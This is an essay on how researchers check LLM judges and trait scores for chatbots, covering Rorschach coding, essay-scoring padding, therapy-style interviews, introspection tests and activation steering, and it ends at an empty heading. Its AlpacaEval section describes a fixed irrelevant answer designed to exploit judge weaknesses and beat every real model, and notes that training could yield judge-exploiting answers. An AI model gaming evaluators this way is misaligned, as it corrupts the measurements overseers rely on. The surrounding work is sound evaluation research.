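When a property is rare, most texts in an ordinary validation sample can serve as null texts. Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, tested a language model on a Rorschach code called Morbid Content. The code applies when someone sees a damaged object, such as "a bug smashed on a windshield", or attributes sadness or distress to what they see. Only about 5% of responses qualify, so a scorer that found morbid images everywhere would do badly on ordinary records. Accuracy alone would not be enough to evaluate the scorer, because always answering "absent" would be about 95% accurate and miss every response that qualifies.

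Pimentel and Meyer developed the prompt on 60 responses, half of them morbid, so that they could see both false positives and false negatives. They reviewed cases where the model disagreed with trained assessors, then clarified the rules, added counterexamples and tightened the exclusions. The final system tidied each response in one step and classified it in another, using a new session for every response so that mistakes could not carry over.

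The system was then tested on 2,176 responses from 84 hospital patients, with morbid responses at their natural frequency. Its agreement with the assessors on single responses, corrected for chance, was 0.72 to 0.74 (kappa). Agreement on each patient's total was 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

These figures imply few false positives. If 5% of the responses were morbid and the system marked as many as the assessors did, a kappa of 0.73 would mean about 28 false positives among 2,067 responses, a rate of 1.4%. At that rate, a patient who gave 26 responses, none of them morbid, would still have about a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

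The rate is far below the 37% for the personality judge, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A judge can mostly tell from the words on the page whether a response mentions a broken wing. Deciding whether a paragraph sounds guarded takes more inference, which leaves more room for the judge to give an answer that the text doesn't support. Pimentel and Meyer had also spent a stage of their work looking for errors.

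Pimentel and Meyer checked the totals against questionnaire scales for depression, anxiety and related distress. The system's totals correlated with these scales at 0.59 to 0.71, and the assessors' totals at 0.54 to 0.65. Correlations this high are unusual for the Rorschach, and they arose partly because the sample consisted of patients who had approached both tests in a similar way. Pimentel and Meyer acknowledge this and use the correlations only to show that the system's counts behave like human ones.

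This is good evidence that a language model can apply a clear coding rule to people's inkblot answers. It doesn't show how the model would score a chatbot's longer, more polished answers, or whether morbid images in those answers indicate anything about the chatbot.

### Gibberish and padding in student answers

Companies that score essays by computer have had to worry about empty fluency for longer, because students have a reason to exploit it. According to Walsh and Ivan, some early systems gave higher scores when a student repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and stock phrases such as "on the other hand" could affect scores disproportionately. They also cite a 2025 finding by Ravindran and Choi that repeating the text raised a more modern system's scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale.

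By contrast, the system that Walsh and Ivan tested gave an answer a lower score when its text was repeated. Adding a sentence that named the skill under assessment barely changed the average score, which was 3.09 with the sentence and 3.11 without it. These results support their conclusion that the system is generally robust to meaningless padding. The one stock sentence they tested, a promise to be respectful and non-judgmental, raised scores slightly, but it is arguably relevant to some of the skills.

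Mismatched answers are a better test than gibberish of how such a system scores fluent text that lacks the skill. In the spelling experiment described earlier, scores fell sharply only when the text was nearly unreadable, apparently because the underlying GPT-5 models could read answers that most people would struggle to read. In the mismatch test, the system gave its lowest score to 3.7% of correctly matched answers, 13.2% of answers moved to another question about the same skill, and 35% of answers moved to a question about a different skill.

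Walsh and Ivan also had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language while keeping the meaning. They measured the reading level of the rewritten answers as a school grade, using a formula based on word and sentence length.

| Reading grade of the answers | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
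| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

They fairly describe the differences as very small or negligible for answers up to about six grades apart. Over the whole range, though, scores rise by 0.33 points, almost twice the effect of the stock sentence. The simplest versions are also the shortest, so lost content may explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain why the most complex version outscored the longer originals. An effect of this size would hardly matter to a student receiving feedback, but it could change the ranking of chatbots whose trait scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

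Human scorers show such effects too. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which spelling errors made a large difference to human scores, so an automated scorer may sometimes be less biased than a person. They tested only one system and warn that the results may not hold for other designs or weaker models. None of their experiments changed the order of an answer's sentences, so it is unclear whether the system would detect incoherent reasoning.

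### One irrelevant answer that beat every real model

The best-known null-response result for judge models concerns answer quality, not psychological traits. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge model compares each of a system's answers with a reference model's answer. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the system's answer, and a length-controlled version adjusts for judges' preference for long answers.

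Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same irrelevant answer to all 805 instructions. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified score by a real model at the time. On MT-Bench, where the judge rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10, a fixed answer averaged 9.55, compared with 8.96 for the best real model.

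The researchers designed the answer to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Fixed answers written only to be persuasive won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, so an ordinary null-response test would have missed the problem. A false-positive rate applies only to the kinds of text tested, and a judge may be reliable on those and fail completely on another kind.

For most trait scores, the result under 1% is probably the better guide, because a chatbot's answer to a question about loneliness isn't designed to beat the judge. It would be a poor guide if the chatbot's developers had trained it to raise that judge's scores, since training could produce answers that exploit weaknesses in the judge without anyone intending it.

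Correcting for length raised the fixed answer's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the answer was short. A null response much shorter than the real answers can benefit from a correction meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly.

The judge in these experiments was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Much more capable models have since replaced it, so the 86.5% is not an estimate for a current judge. More recently, researchers have found simpler faults, including the preferences between blank texts that Usami and colleagues reported in 2026, although the model with those preferences was small and fairly old.

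### Random words in creativity tests

A null response should normally get a low score. In some creativity tests, random text gets a high one.

These tests score originality by the distance between words. A program represents each word by a list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in a large body of text, and treats words with similar lists as close in meaning. The usual measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

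distance = 1 − cos θ

Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors at a small angle to each other and get a distance near 0, while unrelated words get a distance near 1. The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. For a brick, "build a wall" might get a distance of 0.3, "grind it into pigment" 0.7, and a noun drawn from the dictionary, such as "parliament", 0.9 (all three figures are invented). The noun is further from "brick" than any sensible use, even though it isn't a use.

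Random words are therefore a demanding baseline. A chatbot can score below them and still be creative, because a useful answer has to stay connected to the question. If it scores close to them, it may be highly original or may be producing nonsense, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

Comparison with random lists makes more sense when the task requires only unrelated words. In the Divergent Association Task, people name nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A random list will sometimes include a related pair, such as "river" and "boat", which a careful person would avoid. Someone can therefore beat the average random list by following the instructions well. But a program that drew many random lists and kept the highest-scoring one would also beat it, so this score still needs the correction for the best of several guessers.

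Researchers can avoid part of the problem by having a judge model rate the ideas instead of measuring distances. Pimentel and Meyer list scoring the Alternate Uses Task among the promising uses of language models as raters. The judge should give random words a low score, such as "parliament" as a use for a brick, and if it doesn't, it is measuring strangeness.

### Scoring the trait and the coherence separately

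Random words show why a trait score often needs to be paired with a coherence score, which measures whether the text makes sense. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used both scores in *Steering at the Source*, a study of activation steering, which strengthens a trait by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal state as it writes. They steered two small open models towards six personas, including malicious, humorous and defeatist ones. GPT-4.1-mini gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence.

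The trait instructions handle null responses well. They tell the judge to consider only the trait, to give 0 if it is absent, and to record a refusal as a refusal instead of a number. This prevents refusals from being counted as low trait scores and lowering the average.

Steering harder strengthened the trait but damaged the text, and coherence collapsed sooner when the researchers steered towards a persona than when they steered away from it. This damage did not show up in general ability tests. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Good results on other tests therefore don't show that the texts behind a model's trait score were readable.

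The two scores are not fully independent. A coherent response is defined partly as one without made-up facts, and one of the six personas is a model that makes up facts, so for that persona a high trait score almost guarantees a low coherence score. The same judge also gives both scores, so the same error could affect both. Izawa and colleagues report that human evaluations were consistent with the judge's.

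Their "neutral" instructions would need changing before anyone used them to produce trait-free texts, because they produce texts that express the opposite of the trait. The neutral instruction for the passionate persona is to use a "cool, detached voice", and the one for the defeatist persona is to give confident answers focused on solutions. This suited the study, which was meant to contrast two kinds of writing. But such texts should be easier for a judge to reject than ordinary prose, so a false-positive test that used them would underestimate the judge's false-positive rate.

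Coherence scores can also provide the readability check recommended earlier for baseline texts. If the chatbot's real answers score about 95 out of 100 for coherence, gardening advice that also scores 95 is a fair comparison, but a scrambled version that scores 5 is not.

### What the judge is told about the author

A judge's score can depend on the prompt as well as the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether naming the author changes the score. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models wrote no text, so style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

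Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Most of this gap disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Those two, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality. Mistral Large 3 gave other models' selections an average of 6.02 out of 7, so a 6 from that judge is almost no evidence that a selection is good.

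The researchers then matched selections that a judge had rated about equally, and labelled each one as the judge's own or another language model's. Half the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, and the true source made no detectable difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six of the ten judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

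The same kind of effect appeared in a smaller experiment with research proposals rated on ten-point scales. The "own" label raised the overall rating by about 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. Because a label can move different scores in different directions, its effect on a score for anxiety or deference is hard to predict.

In the picture-story study, four of the models also served as judges and may have favoured their own stories. The unlabelled results make this slightly less worrying but don't rule it out, because Chae and colleagues deliberately removed style, and a shared style is one of the likelier reasons for such favouritism.

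Labels also appear in the prompts of trait judges. *Steering at the Source* presents the text to its judge as a model's response, while *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* presents it as a response in a psychology experiment. A researcher can measure the label's effect by scoring the same trait-free texts under both descriptions. The baseline texts need the same label as the real answers. Otherwise, a gap between a chatbot's answers and human-written passages could come from the difference in labels.

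## Does the score describe the model or the way it was asked?

Even when a judge reads an answer correctly, the trait it scores may come from the question. The chatbot's reply about conversations ending does sound lonely, so a score of 7 is correct. But almost any chatbot might sound lonely when asked what an ending is like.

A neutral-prompt control can test whether the score depends on how the chatbot was asked. The researcher gives the same chatbot a matched question that doesn't invite the trait, then scores the reply. In the earlier example that reply scored 2, so the wording of the question made a difference of five points. A null response can't be used for this test, because its text is the same whichever chatbot the researcher is studying.

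To learn whether any of those five points come from the chatbot rather than the question, the researcher needs to test a second chatbot the same way. If it also scores 7 and 2, the 7 reflects how chatbots answer that question. If it scores 3 and 2, the tender question raised its score by one point and the first chatbot's by five. That four-point difference describes the first chatbot, provided it holds up over more questions.

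### Chatbots as therapy clients

The most detailed framing experiments of this kind are in *When AI Takes the Couch*, by Afshin Khadangi and four colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. Their protocol, PsAIch, first cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked them questions from a list written for human therapists. Gemini compared the people behind its training to "Strict Parents" and called attempts to test its safety "gaslighting on an industrial scale", though no prompt had described training as painful. Anthropic's Claude declined the client role, said it had no feelings and turned the conversation back to the user, so the study has no scores for it.

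The other three models then took a battery of human questionnaires, and changing only the format could move a score from one end of the scale to the other. ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode scored 80, the maximum, on a worry questionnaire given one item at a time, but 16, the minimum, when it received all the items at once.

The July 2026 version of the study reports four controlled experiments with 525 sessions, split evenly among two variants of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini. The sessions produced 7,600 coded records. About 1,000 are questionnaire answers, totals and checks on whether the model recognised the questionnaire. The other 6,600 are texts, each checked for 11 motifs, such as shame, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation, limits on behaviour and references to training. Whoever did the coding could not see which condition a text came from.

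### The anxiety score follows the framing

One experiment asked the same 13 open questions in four interview styles. A warm therapist offered support and trust. A cognitive therapist asked the model to restate each answer in a more balanced way. A neutral interviewer avoided emotional language. A "boundary" interviewer told the model to say so if claiming feelings would be misleading.

Each session ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. For people, the moderate range starts at 10 and the severe range at 15. The table also gives the average number of motifs per answer. The researchers divided motifs into affective ones, such as shame, and structural ones, such as limits and training.

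| Interview style (25 sessions each) | Average GAD-7 | Moderate or severe | Affective motifs | Structural motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapist | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| Cognitive therapist | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral interviewer | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Boundary | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

An average of 0.04 means the 25 neutral sessions scored one point in total. (In one boundary session the model declined every item, so the boundary average covers 24 sessions.) The models recognised the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test, which worries supporters of indirect tests, cannot explain the gap between the styles. A researcher would report moderate anxiety using only the warm style and none using only the neutral style.

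The cognitive therapy result needs particular care because the instructions assumed that the model held negative beliefs. After every answer, the researchers told the model to find a part that "sounds like a global negative belief" and rephrase it. The model had followed 13 of these instructions before it took the questionnaire. The warm style assumed less, but it still cast the model as a client in need of support.

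The zeros don't establish that the models are calm, either. GAD-7 respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks. A chatbot in a new conversation with its memory switched off has no record of the last two weeks, so "not at all" could be the literal answer. The boundary instruction also invited the model to disown feelings. The neutral interview is the better control because it didn't include that invitation.

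It is still unclear how the warm style raises the score. The instructions might raise it directly, or the model might write 13 anxious answers and then fill in the questionnaire to match them. The researchers removed the conversation history in a different experiment, which did not include the GAD-7. Giving the questionnaire straight after the warm instructions would help separate the two explanations and take only a few minutes per session.

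### Training themes outside therapy

The themes about training are harder to attribute to the therapy setting. In the largest experiment, half of the 200 sessions ran as continuous conversations. In the other half, each question went into a new chat with no record of the earlier questions. The total number of motifs was only 0.13 standard deviations higher in the continuous conversations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.41).

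This is good evidence that the themes don't depend on a story that builds up over a session. It is less complete than the average suggests, because the effect varied between products and was clearly positive for Grok Fast. The researchers could rule out an average effect of 0.5 standard deviations but not one of 0.3.

They also treat the first answers as evidence, because continuous and reset sessions both began with an average of 2.33 motifs. But the first question has no history in either condition, so the two averages could differ only by chance. This average does show that the themes appeared immediately, in response to the instructions and a single question.

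Every new chat repeated those instructions, so the experiment removed the model's earlier answers but kept the framing. The clearest example is the final question, which began "Now, returning to the earlier conversation" and asked which themes kept recurring. The reset sessions had no earlier conversation, but the model's answers still contained about three-quarters as many motifs as in the continuous sessions.

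The strongest evidence against a pure therapy script comes from a mock performance review, in which an evaluator replaced the therapist. The motif total was 0.41 standard deviations higher than in therapy, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.97. Because the interval includes zero, the total may not have risen, but a large fall is unlikely. Direct references to training appeared in 51% of answers, compared with 17% in therapy.

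However, the review instructions told the model to focus on what it optimises for, what failures it worries about and how it handles pressure. The questions raised similar topics. In the history experiment, the question that drew the most motifs asked how the model relates to the people who "evaluate or rely on" it, so an answer about evaluation is unsurprising.

The instructions in other conditions asked for the themes even more directly. One set required the model to write about itself in the third person and gave "constraints" as an example of suitable language, and 99% of the answers mentioned limits or constraints. The boundary instructions asked for the model's "functional constraints" and how it was designed to behave, and produced the most structural motifs of any style in the table. The neutral interview is better evidence because its instructions didn't mention constraints or design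 and the answers still averaged 2.54 structural motifs, though it used the same questions about purpose, failure and evaluators.

The structural motifs also have a plainer explanation, which is that a chatbot answering a question about its "earliest days" accurately has little to mention except its training. A reply such as "I was trained on a large dataset, and there are limits on what I can do" would probably count as two motifs, though nothing in it suggests conflict or distress. The researchers call their total the "Alignment Trauma Motif Index" in one place and, more fittingly, the "Alignment Themed Motif Index" in another.

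Shame behaves more like the anxiety score. When the researchers banned words about training, direct references fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers, but shame barely changed (42.3% before and 44.0% after). When they asked for unemotional language in the third person, shame appeared in none of the 175 answers. A model can evidently tell the story without the technical vocabulary, but whether the story includes shame depends on the tone requested.

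The researchers also contradicted the model mid-session with an "authoritative" summary stating that it felt no shame and did not see evaluation as punishment. The motifs did not decline detectably (the change was +0.29 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.85). As the researchers acknowledge, the summary mentioned training and punishment, so it may have kept those subjects in the conversation.

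The paper concludes that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", meaning a recurring pattern in the output, not an experience. The experiments support a stable tendency to bring up training, evaluation and limits when someone asks these models about themselves. They give less support for calling this a conflict, because the motifs that suggest conflict are mostly the affective ones, which fell by more than three-quarters from the warm interviews to the neutral ones.

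The motif profiles were also nearly the same across the three model families, with similarities of 0.947 to 0.971 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Any two profiles of positive rates will look fairly similar on this measure, so a better test would be whether someone could identify the model from its motifs. Giving the models a different identity would also help, since a lighthouse keeper, for example, would have no reason to mention a chatbot's training. The researchers plan to test alternative identities in future work.

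### Whether anyone coded unrelated text

A false-positive test for the motifs would apply the same codes to texts unrelated to a model's life, and the study comes close to doing this. In 400 of the sessions, the researchers interrupted the interview with two ordinary tasks, such as working out a train's average speed or summarising *Cinderella*, and coded all 800 answers for the same motifs. The share of sessions with at least one motif in these answers ranged from 0% to 61%, depending on the model and the experiment.

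The researchers interpret this as spillover from the interview. That may be right, but it could partly be coding error. *Cinderella* is about a girl whose family mistreats her and values her for her housework, so even a plain summary might be coded as expressing shame or worth that depends on usefulness.

A summary from a model that nobody had interviewed would help settle the matter, but the study doesn't include one. The reset sessions offer a partial check, because the tasks were given in new chats that contained only the interview instructions. The researchers report the rates by model and experiment without separating these sessions, but they have released the coded data, so others could separate them.

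The study also gives no measure of agreement between independent coders, and leaves independent coding to later work. Hiding the condition labels was sensible, but the texts often revealed the condition. When the instructions invited the models to be cautious about claiming feelings, 98.9% of the answers contained a disclaimer. A coder could also guess which instructions had produced an answer that referred to "the model" throughout.

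### Critics and the reply

The dispute over what the stories mean began with the first version of the study. According to TV Azteca's *¿Y si la IA también necesitara terapia?*, Andrey Kormilitzin of the University of Oxford attributed the answers to the many psychological texts and therapy transcripts in the training data, and rejected the idea that the answers revealed internal states. Khadangi thought the consistent patterns suggested that training had produced a central model of the self. HMP Global's *Can AI chatbots experience trauma* also reports that the researchers thought the answers were more than scripted role-play because the models were consistent.

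The July 2026 version accepts part of Kormilitzin's argument, that therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and clinical worksheets in the training data explain how a model can sound distressed. But it argues that this doesn't explain why the models produced the same few themes out of all the stories a client might tell. It makes no claim about where in the model the pattern comes from.

These positions are closer than they look, since a model could learn a stable habit from therapy texts. Kormilitzin's explanation fits the anxiety scores well, because they appeared with the therapy language and vanished without it. The choice of themes needs a further explanation, but the questions and the facts of a chatbot's existence may supply much of it. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, summarised the finding for general readers as something that might happen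 if a person speaks to an AI like a therapist, which seems a fair description of the anxiety results.

### Answer order in surveys

Researchers had found a simpler version of the problem in multiple-choice surveys. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The smallest was a version of GPT-2 and the most capable was GPT-4, so the results describe older models. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter.

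All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter "A", and many favoured it. Suppose a model always picks "A" when asked its sex. Its answers will appear to represent a population of only men if "male" is listed first, and only women if the options are reversed. Averaging over both orders gives half men and half women, the same split expected from random answers.

The researchers averaged over the possible orders in the same way and measured how evenly each model spread its answers:

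normalised entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log k

Here *k* is the number of options and *pᵢ* is the average probability of option *i*. The result is 1 if all the options are equally likely and 0 if the model always gives the same answer. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, scored close to 1 on every question. People's answers score lower on some questions. For example, nearly everyone answers "no" when a survey asks whether they have given birth in the past year.

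Models further trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but this did not consistently bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 resembled the American population most, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers 50–50 will always look closer to a group that splits 55–45 than to one that splits 90–10, whatever it learned in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys as well, where the groups that the models seemed to represent best were generally those whose own answers were most evenly spread. This undermined earlier claims about whose opinions the models represent.

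Later results were more mixed. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) found that ten models gave nearly the same letter every time until the researchers shuffled the options, and then chose the four letters about equally often. Three models based on Mistral kept much the same answers in any order. Another five mostly kept choosing "yes" wherever it appeared, although the correct answer was usually "no". An answer that stays the same after reordering reflects something other than position, but it can still be wrong. In 2025, reversing the options still changed the answers in the study by Jung and colleagues.

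The same bias can affect a model that scores text. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) compares it to the shortcuts survey respondents take when they settle for a good-enough answer, and recommends varying the order of the labels.

Averaging works for answer order because the effect of listing "male" first is of no interest in itself, but it works badly for framing. The average GAD-7 score across the four interview styles is about 6.8, which falls in the mild range for people and is far from the average for any single style. When a score depends this much on how the questions are asked, the results for each framing are more informative than their mean.

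### Changing the model and keeping the question

The therapy experiments changed the framing but not the models. Researchers can also ask the same question while altering the model's internal state, in which case the wording cannot explain any change in the answer.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, first published in 2025, on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activity when someone asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

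Trials without an injection measure how often the model falsely reports an injected thought. The production models made no false reports in 100 such trials. With an injection, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Even if its true rate of false reports were 3%, about the highest rate plausible after 100 trials with none, a correct report would be roughly seven times as likely with an injection as a false report would be without one.

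That 20% comes from the best combination of injection strength and position in the model, so other settings would give lower figures. Choosing the best setting cannot easily explain the result, though, because a success required the model to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and to identify the right concept. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise, which suggests that injection does not simply make the model more likely to agree.

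The no-injection trials mattered most for the other models, whose claims might have passed for introspection in trials with injections alone. Base models often claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, and none of them identified real injections more often than it made false reports. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals also had high rates of false reports.

The rate of false reports also depends on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injected thoughts, the answer was yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection hinted at the concept he used. The same model made no false reports under the more detailed prompt, so a false-positive rate from one wording can't serve as the baseline for another.

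Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the model may have invented such details with the prompt's encouragement. The experiment verified only that the model noticed something and named it correctly. Almost everything in the therapy transcripts is the kind of detail that the experiment did not verify.

Other researchers have since repeated the method with open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection, and a Llama model made none in 50. With so few trials, the true rates of false reports could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a frequent guess. It was also among the most common false reports from one Claude version that Lindsey tested, so correctly naming an injected "apple"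 should count for less than correctly naming "amphitheatre".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a model as showing introspective awareness only if it reports a thought more often when a concept is injected than when none is. The researchers tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma3-27B, and for 258 of them the model detected the injection less than 32% of the time.

### Each trait has its own starting level

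Activation steering, which alters a model's personality by changing its internal activations, needs a similar comparison between the steered model and the unmodified one. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) steered a model towards ten traits, two opposite ones for each of the Big Five. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target trait. The table shows seven of the ten traits at the strongest setting reported. The last column divides each rise in score by the largest rise possible, which is 100 minus the unmodified model's score.

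| Trait | Unmodified model | Trait strengthened | Change | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 96.2 | +93.4 | 96% |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 20.8 | +13.1 | 14% |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 96.8 | +83.8 | 96% |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 97.7 | +52.3 | 96% |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 97.1 | +6.3 | 68% |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 92.7 | −0.8 | None |
| Calm | 96.1 | 95.5 | −0.6 | None |

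Scores of 97 for nervousness and 97 for compassion can reflect different amounts of change. The unmodified model already scored 91 for compassion, so the change added only six points. Measuring every trait from the middle of the scale could also hide an increase. The strengthened model's score of 20.8 for self-interest is well below the middle, but it is nearly three times the starting level.

Feng and colleagues attribute the high starting level for dependability, which left little room for a rise, to the model's training. They attribute the small change in self-interest to resistance from its safety training. Measuring each rise as a share of the largest possible rise helps to separate a lack of room from resistance. Compassion rose by fewer points than self-interest, but it covered two-thirds of the distance to the top of the scale, while self-interest covered a seventh.

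The starting levels depend on the questions as well as the model. Feng and colleagues used a separate set of questions for each trait, written to bring that trait out, so a 13 for nervousness and a 45 for outgoingness come from answers to different questions. Scores for opposite traits also don't add up to 100. The unmodified model scored 45.4 for outgoing and 30.5 for solitary, a total of 76, but 63.3 for inventive and 51.1 for its opposite, consistent, a total of 114. The 45.4 therefore doesn't show that the model is slightly less outgoing than average. It is a starting level for measuring change with those questions and that judge, and a different set of questions would need its own.

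## How baselines are reported in model evaluations

Published evaluations of language models often leave out baselines. The clearest evidence of this comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models.

### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. They began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained.

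| What the article reported | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Comparison with people | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure is on the high side because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The comparison with people provides a reference group rather than a baseline, and the main results include no figure for null responses or random text. Judge models scored at least some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, so the score a judge gives an irrelevant answer matters for those benchmarks.

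Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles, and their average agreement beyond chance was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, though errors of this size would not turn 16% into a majority. Most of the benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the figures are only a rough guide to studies of traits.

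Bean and colleagues advise researchers to control for anything a task requires besides what it is meant to measure. If a benchmark requires general knowledge but isn't meant to measure it, they suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score. They also suggest defining a contested concept partly by what it is not. A researcher defining loneliness might specify that describing an empty place doesn't count, and then use that definition to choose the baseline texts.

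They credit earlier recommendations by Reuel and colleagues with covering the whole life of a benchmark, but say that concrete advice on construct validity is still hard to find. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) works on this problem by adapting convergent and discriminant validity, which Campbell and Fiske used to test psychological measures, to 56 AI benchmarks.

For psychological tests, Ye and colleagues say that studies which only give a model a scale and report the score have "limited scientific value". They expect rigorous studies to also check construct validity and reliability across prompts. This standard is sensible, but a study could meet it and still misjudge the level of a trait, because neither check would detect a judge that scores every text too high.

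### What four trait studies compare their scores with

The table covers four studies described earlier: the therapy interviews in *When AI Takes the Couch*, the GenPT tests by Wang and colleagues, the picture stories that Dzega and colleagues collected, and the inkblot study by Csigó and Cserey. "Not found" means the paper doesn't appear to report the comparison, although the researchers may have made it.

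| Comparison | Therapy interviews | GenPT | Picture stories | Inkblots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Random text | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Mismatched pairs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Chance level | Permutation tests between conditions | For stability, but not for accuracy | For agreement between judges only | Not found |
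| Neutral prompt | Neutral interviewer | Tests with no added setting | Not found (three equivalent wordings) | Not found |
| Human norms | Clinical ranges, as a description | Clinical cut-offs for the questionnaires | Expert ratings, to check the judges | Discussed, with no comparison group |
| Another model | Five versions from three companies | Three scoring models | Fifteen models | Three models |

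The first three rows are empty, so readers can't tell what score any of these procedures would give an answer with no relevant content. Walsh and Ivan, and Zhang and colleagues, showed with mismatched pairs that such comparisons are practical.

The two entries for neutral prompts describe different conditions. In the therapy study, the neutral interviewer still asked the model about failure and its inner critic. In GenPT, the neutral condition is the ordinary projective test without a job interview or counselling setting. Both still invite the model to show the trait, which a neutral-prompt control would not do.

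Csigó and Cserey conclude that the models' responses deviated from typical human patterns, but acknowledge that they had no formal human baseline. They report that 83% of healthy people see at least one cooperative human movement in the inkblots, and all three models described cooperative scenes, which suggests a similarity on this feature. The models may well differ from people in other ways, but readers would need the human rate for each feature to judge that.

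Wang and colleagues rely on norms in a less obvious way. One of their inkblot measures counts "popular" responses, which they define as those common in the normative sample. But their inkblots were new, and nobody can know which responses are common until a sample of people has described them.

### Raw score or difference from baseline

Readers can sometimes estimate a missing baseline from the scoring instructions. In GenPT, a picture story with no evidence to score gets a default of 4 out of 7, and a neutral or conventional sentence completion gets a 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. A persona that answered every item with the same irrelevant sentence should therefore get middling scores on both tests.

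For the inkblots, the instructions say to leave a count at zero when in doubt. The score for emotional regulation, before standardisation, is then

2 × controlled colour − (loose colour + 2 × pure colour + grey or black + shading + depth)

where each term is a count of responses of that type. An empty record scores 0. A persona with one controlled colour response and three responses based on shading or depth scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the empty record looks better regulated. These values assume that the scoring model follows its instructions, which a real null-response test would check.

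The baseline can change whether a score looks good or poor. If the judges that Dzega and colleagues used also gave a 4 to stories without aggression, the models' supposedly poor average for aggression was at least 0.9 points above the baseline.

Percentages can be even harder to interpret than raw scores. For a questionnaire about trauma-related shame, *When AI Takes the Couch* lists 100% for external shame for ChatGPT's Standard mode when it answered one item at a time. Its total score was 1 out of 72. The percentages appear to be shares of that total, so the 100% represents a single point.

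### One average for everything

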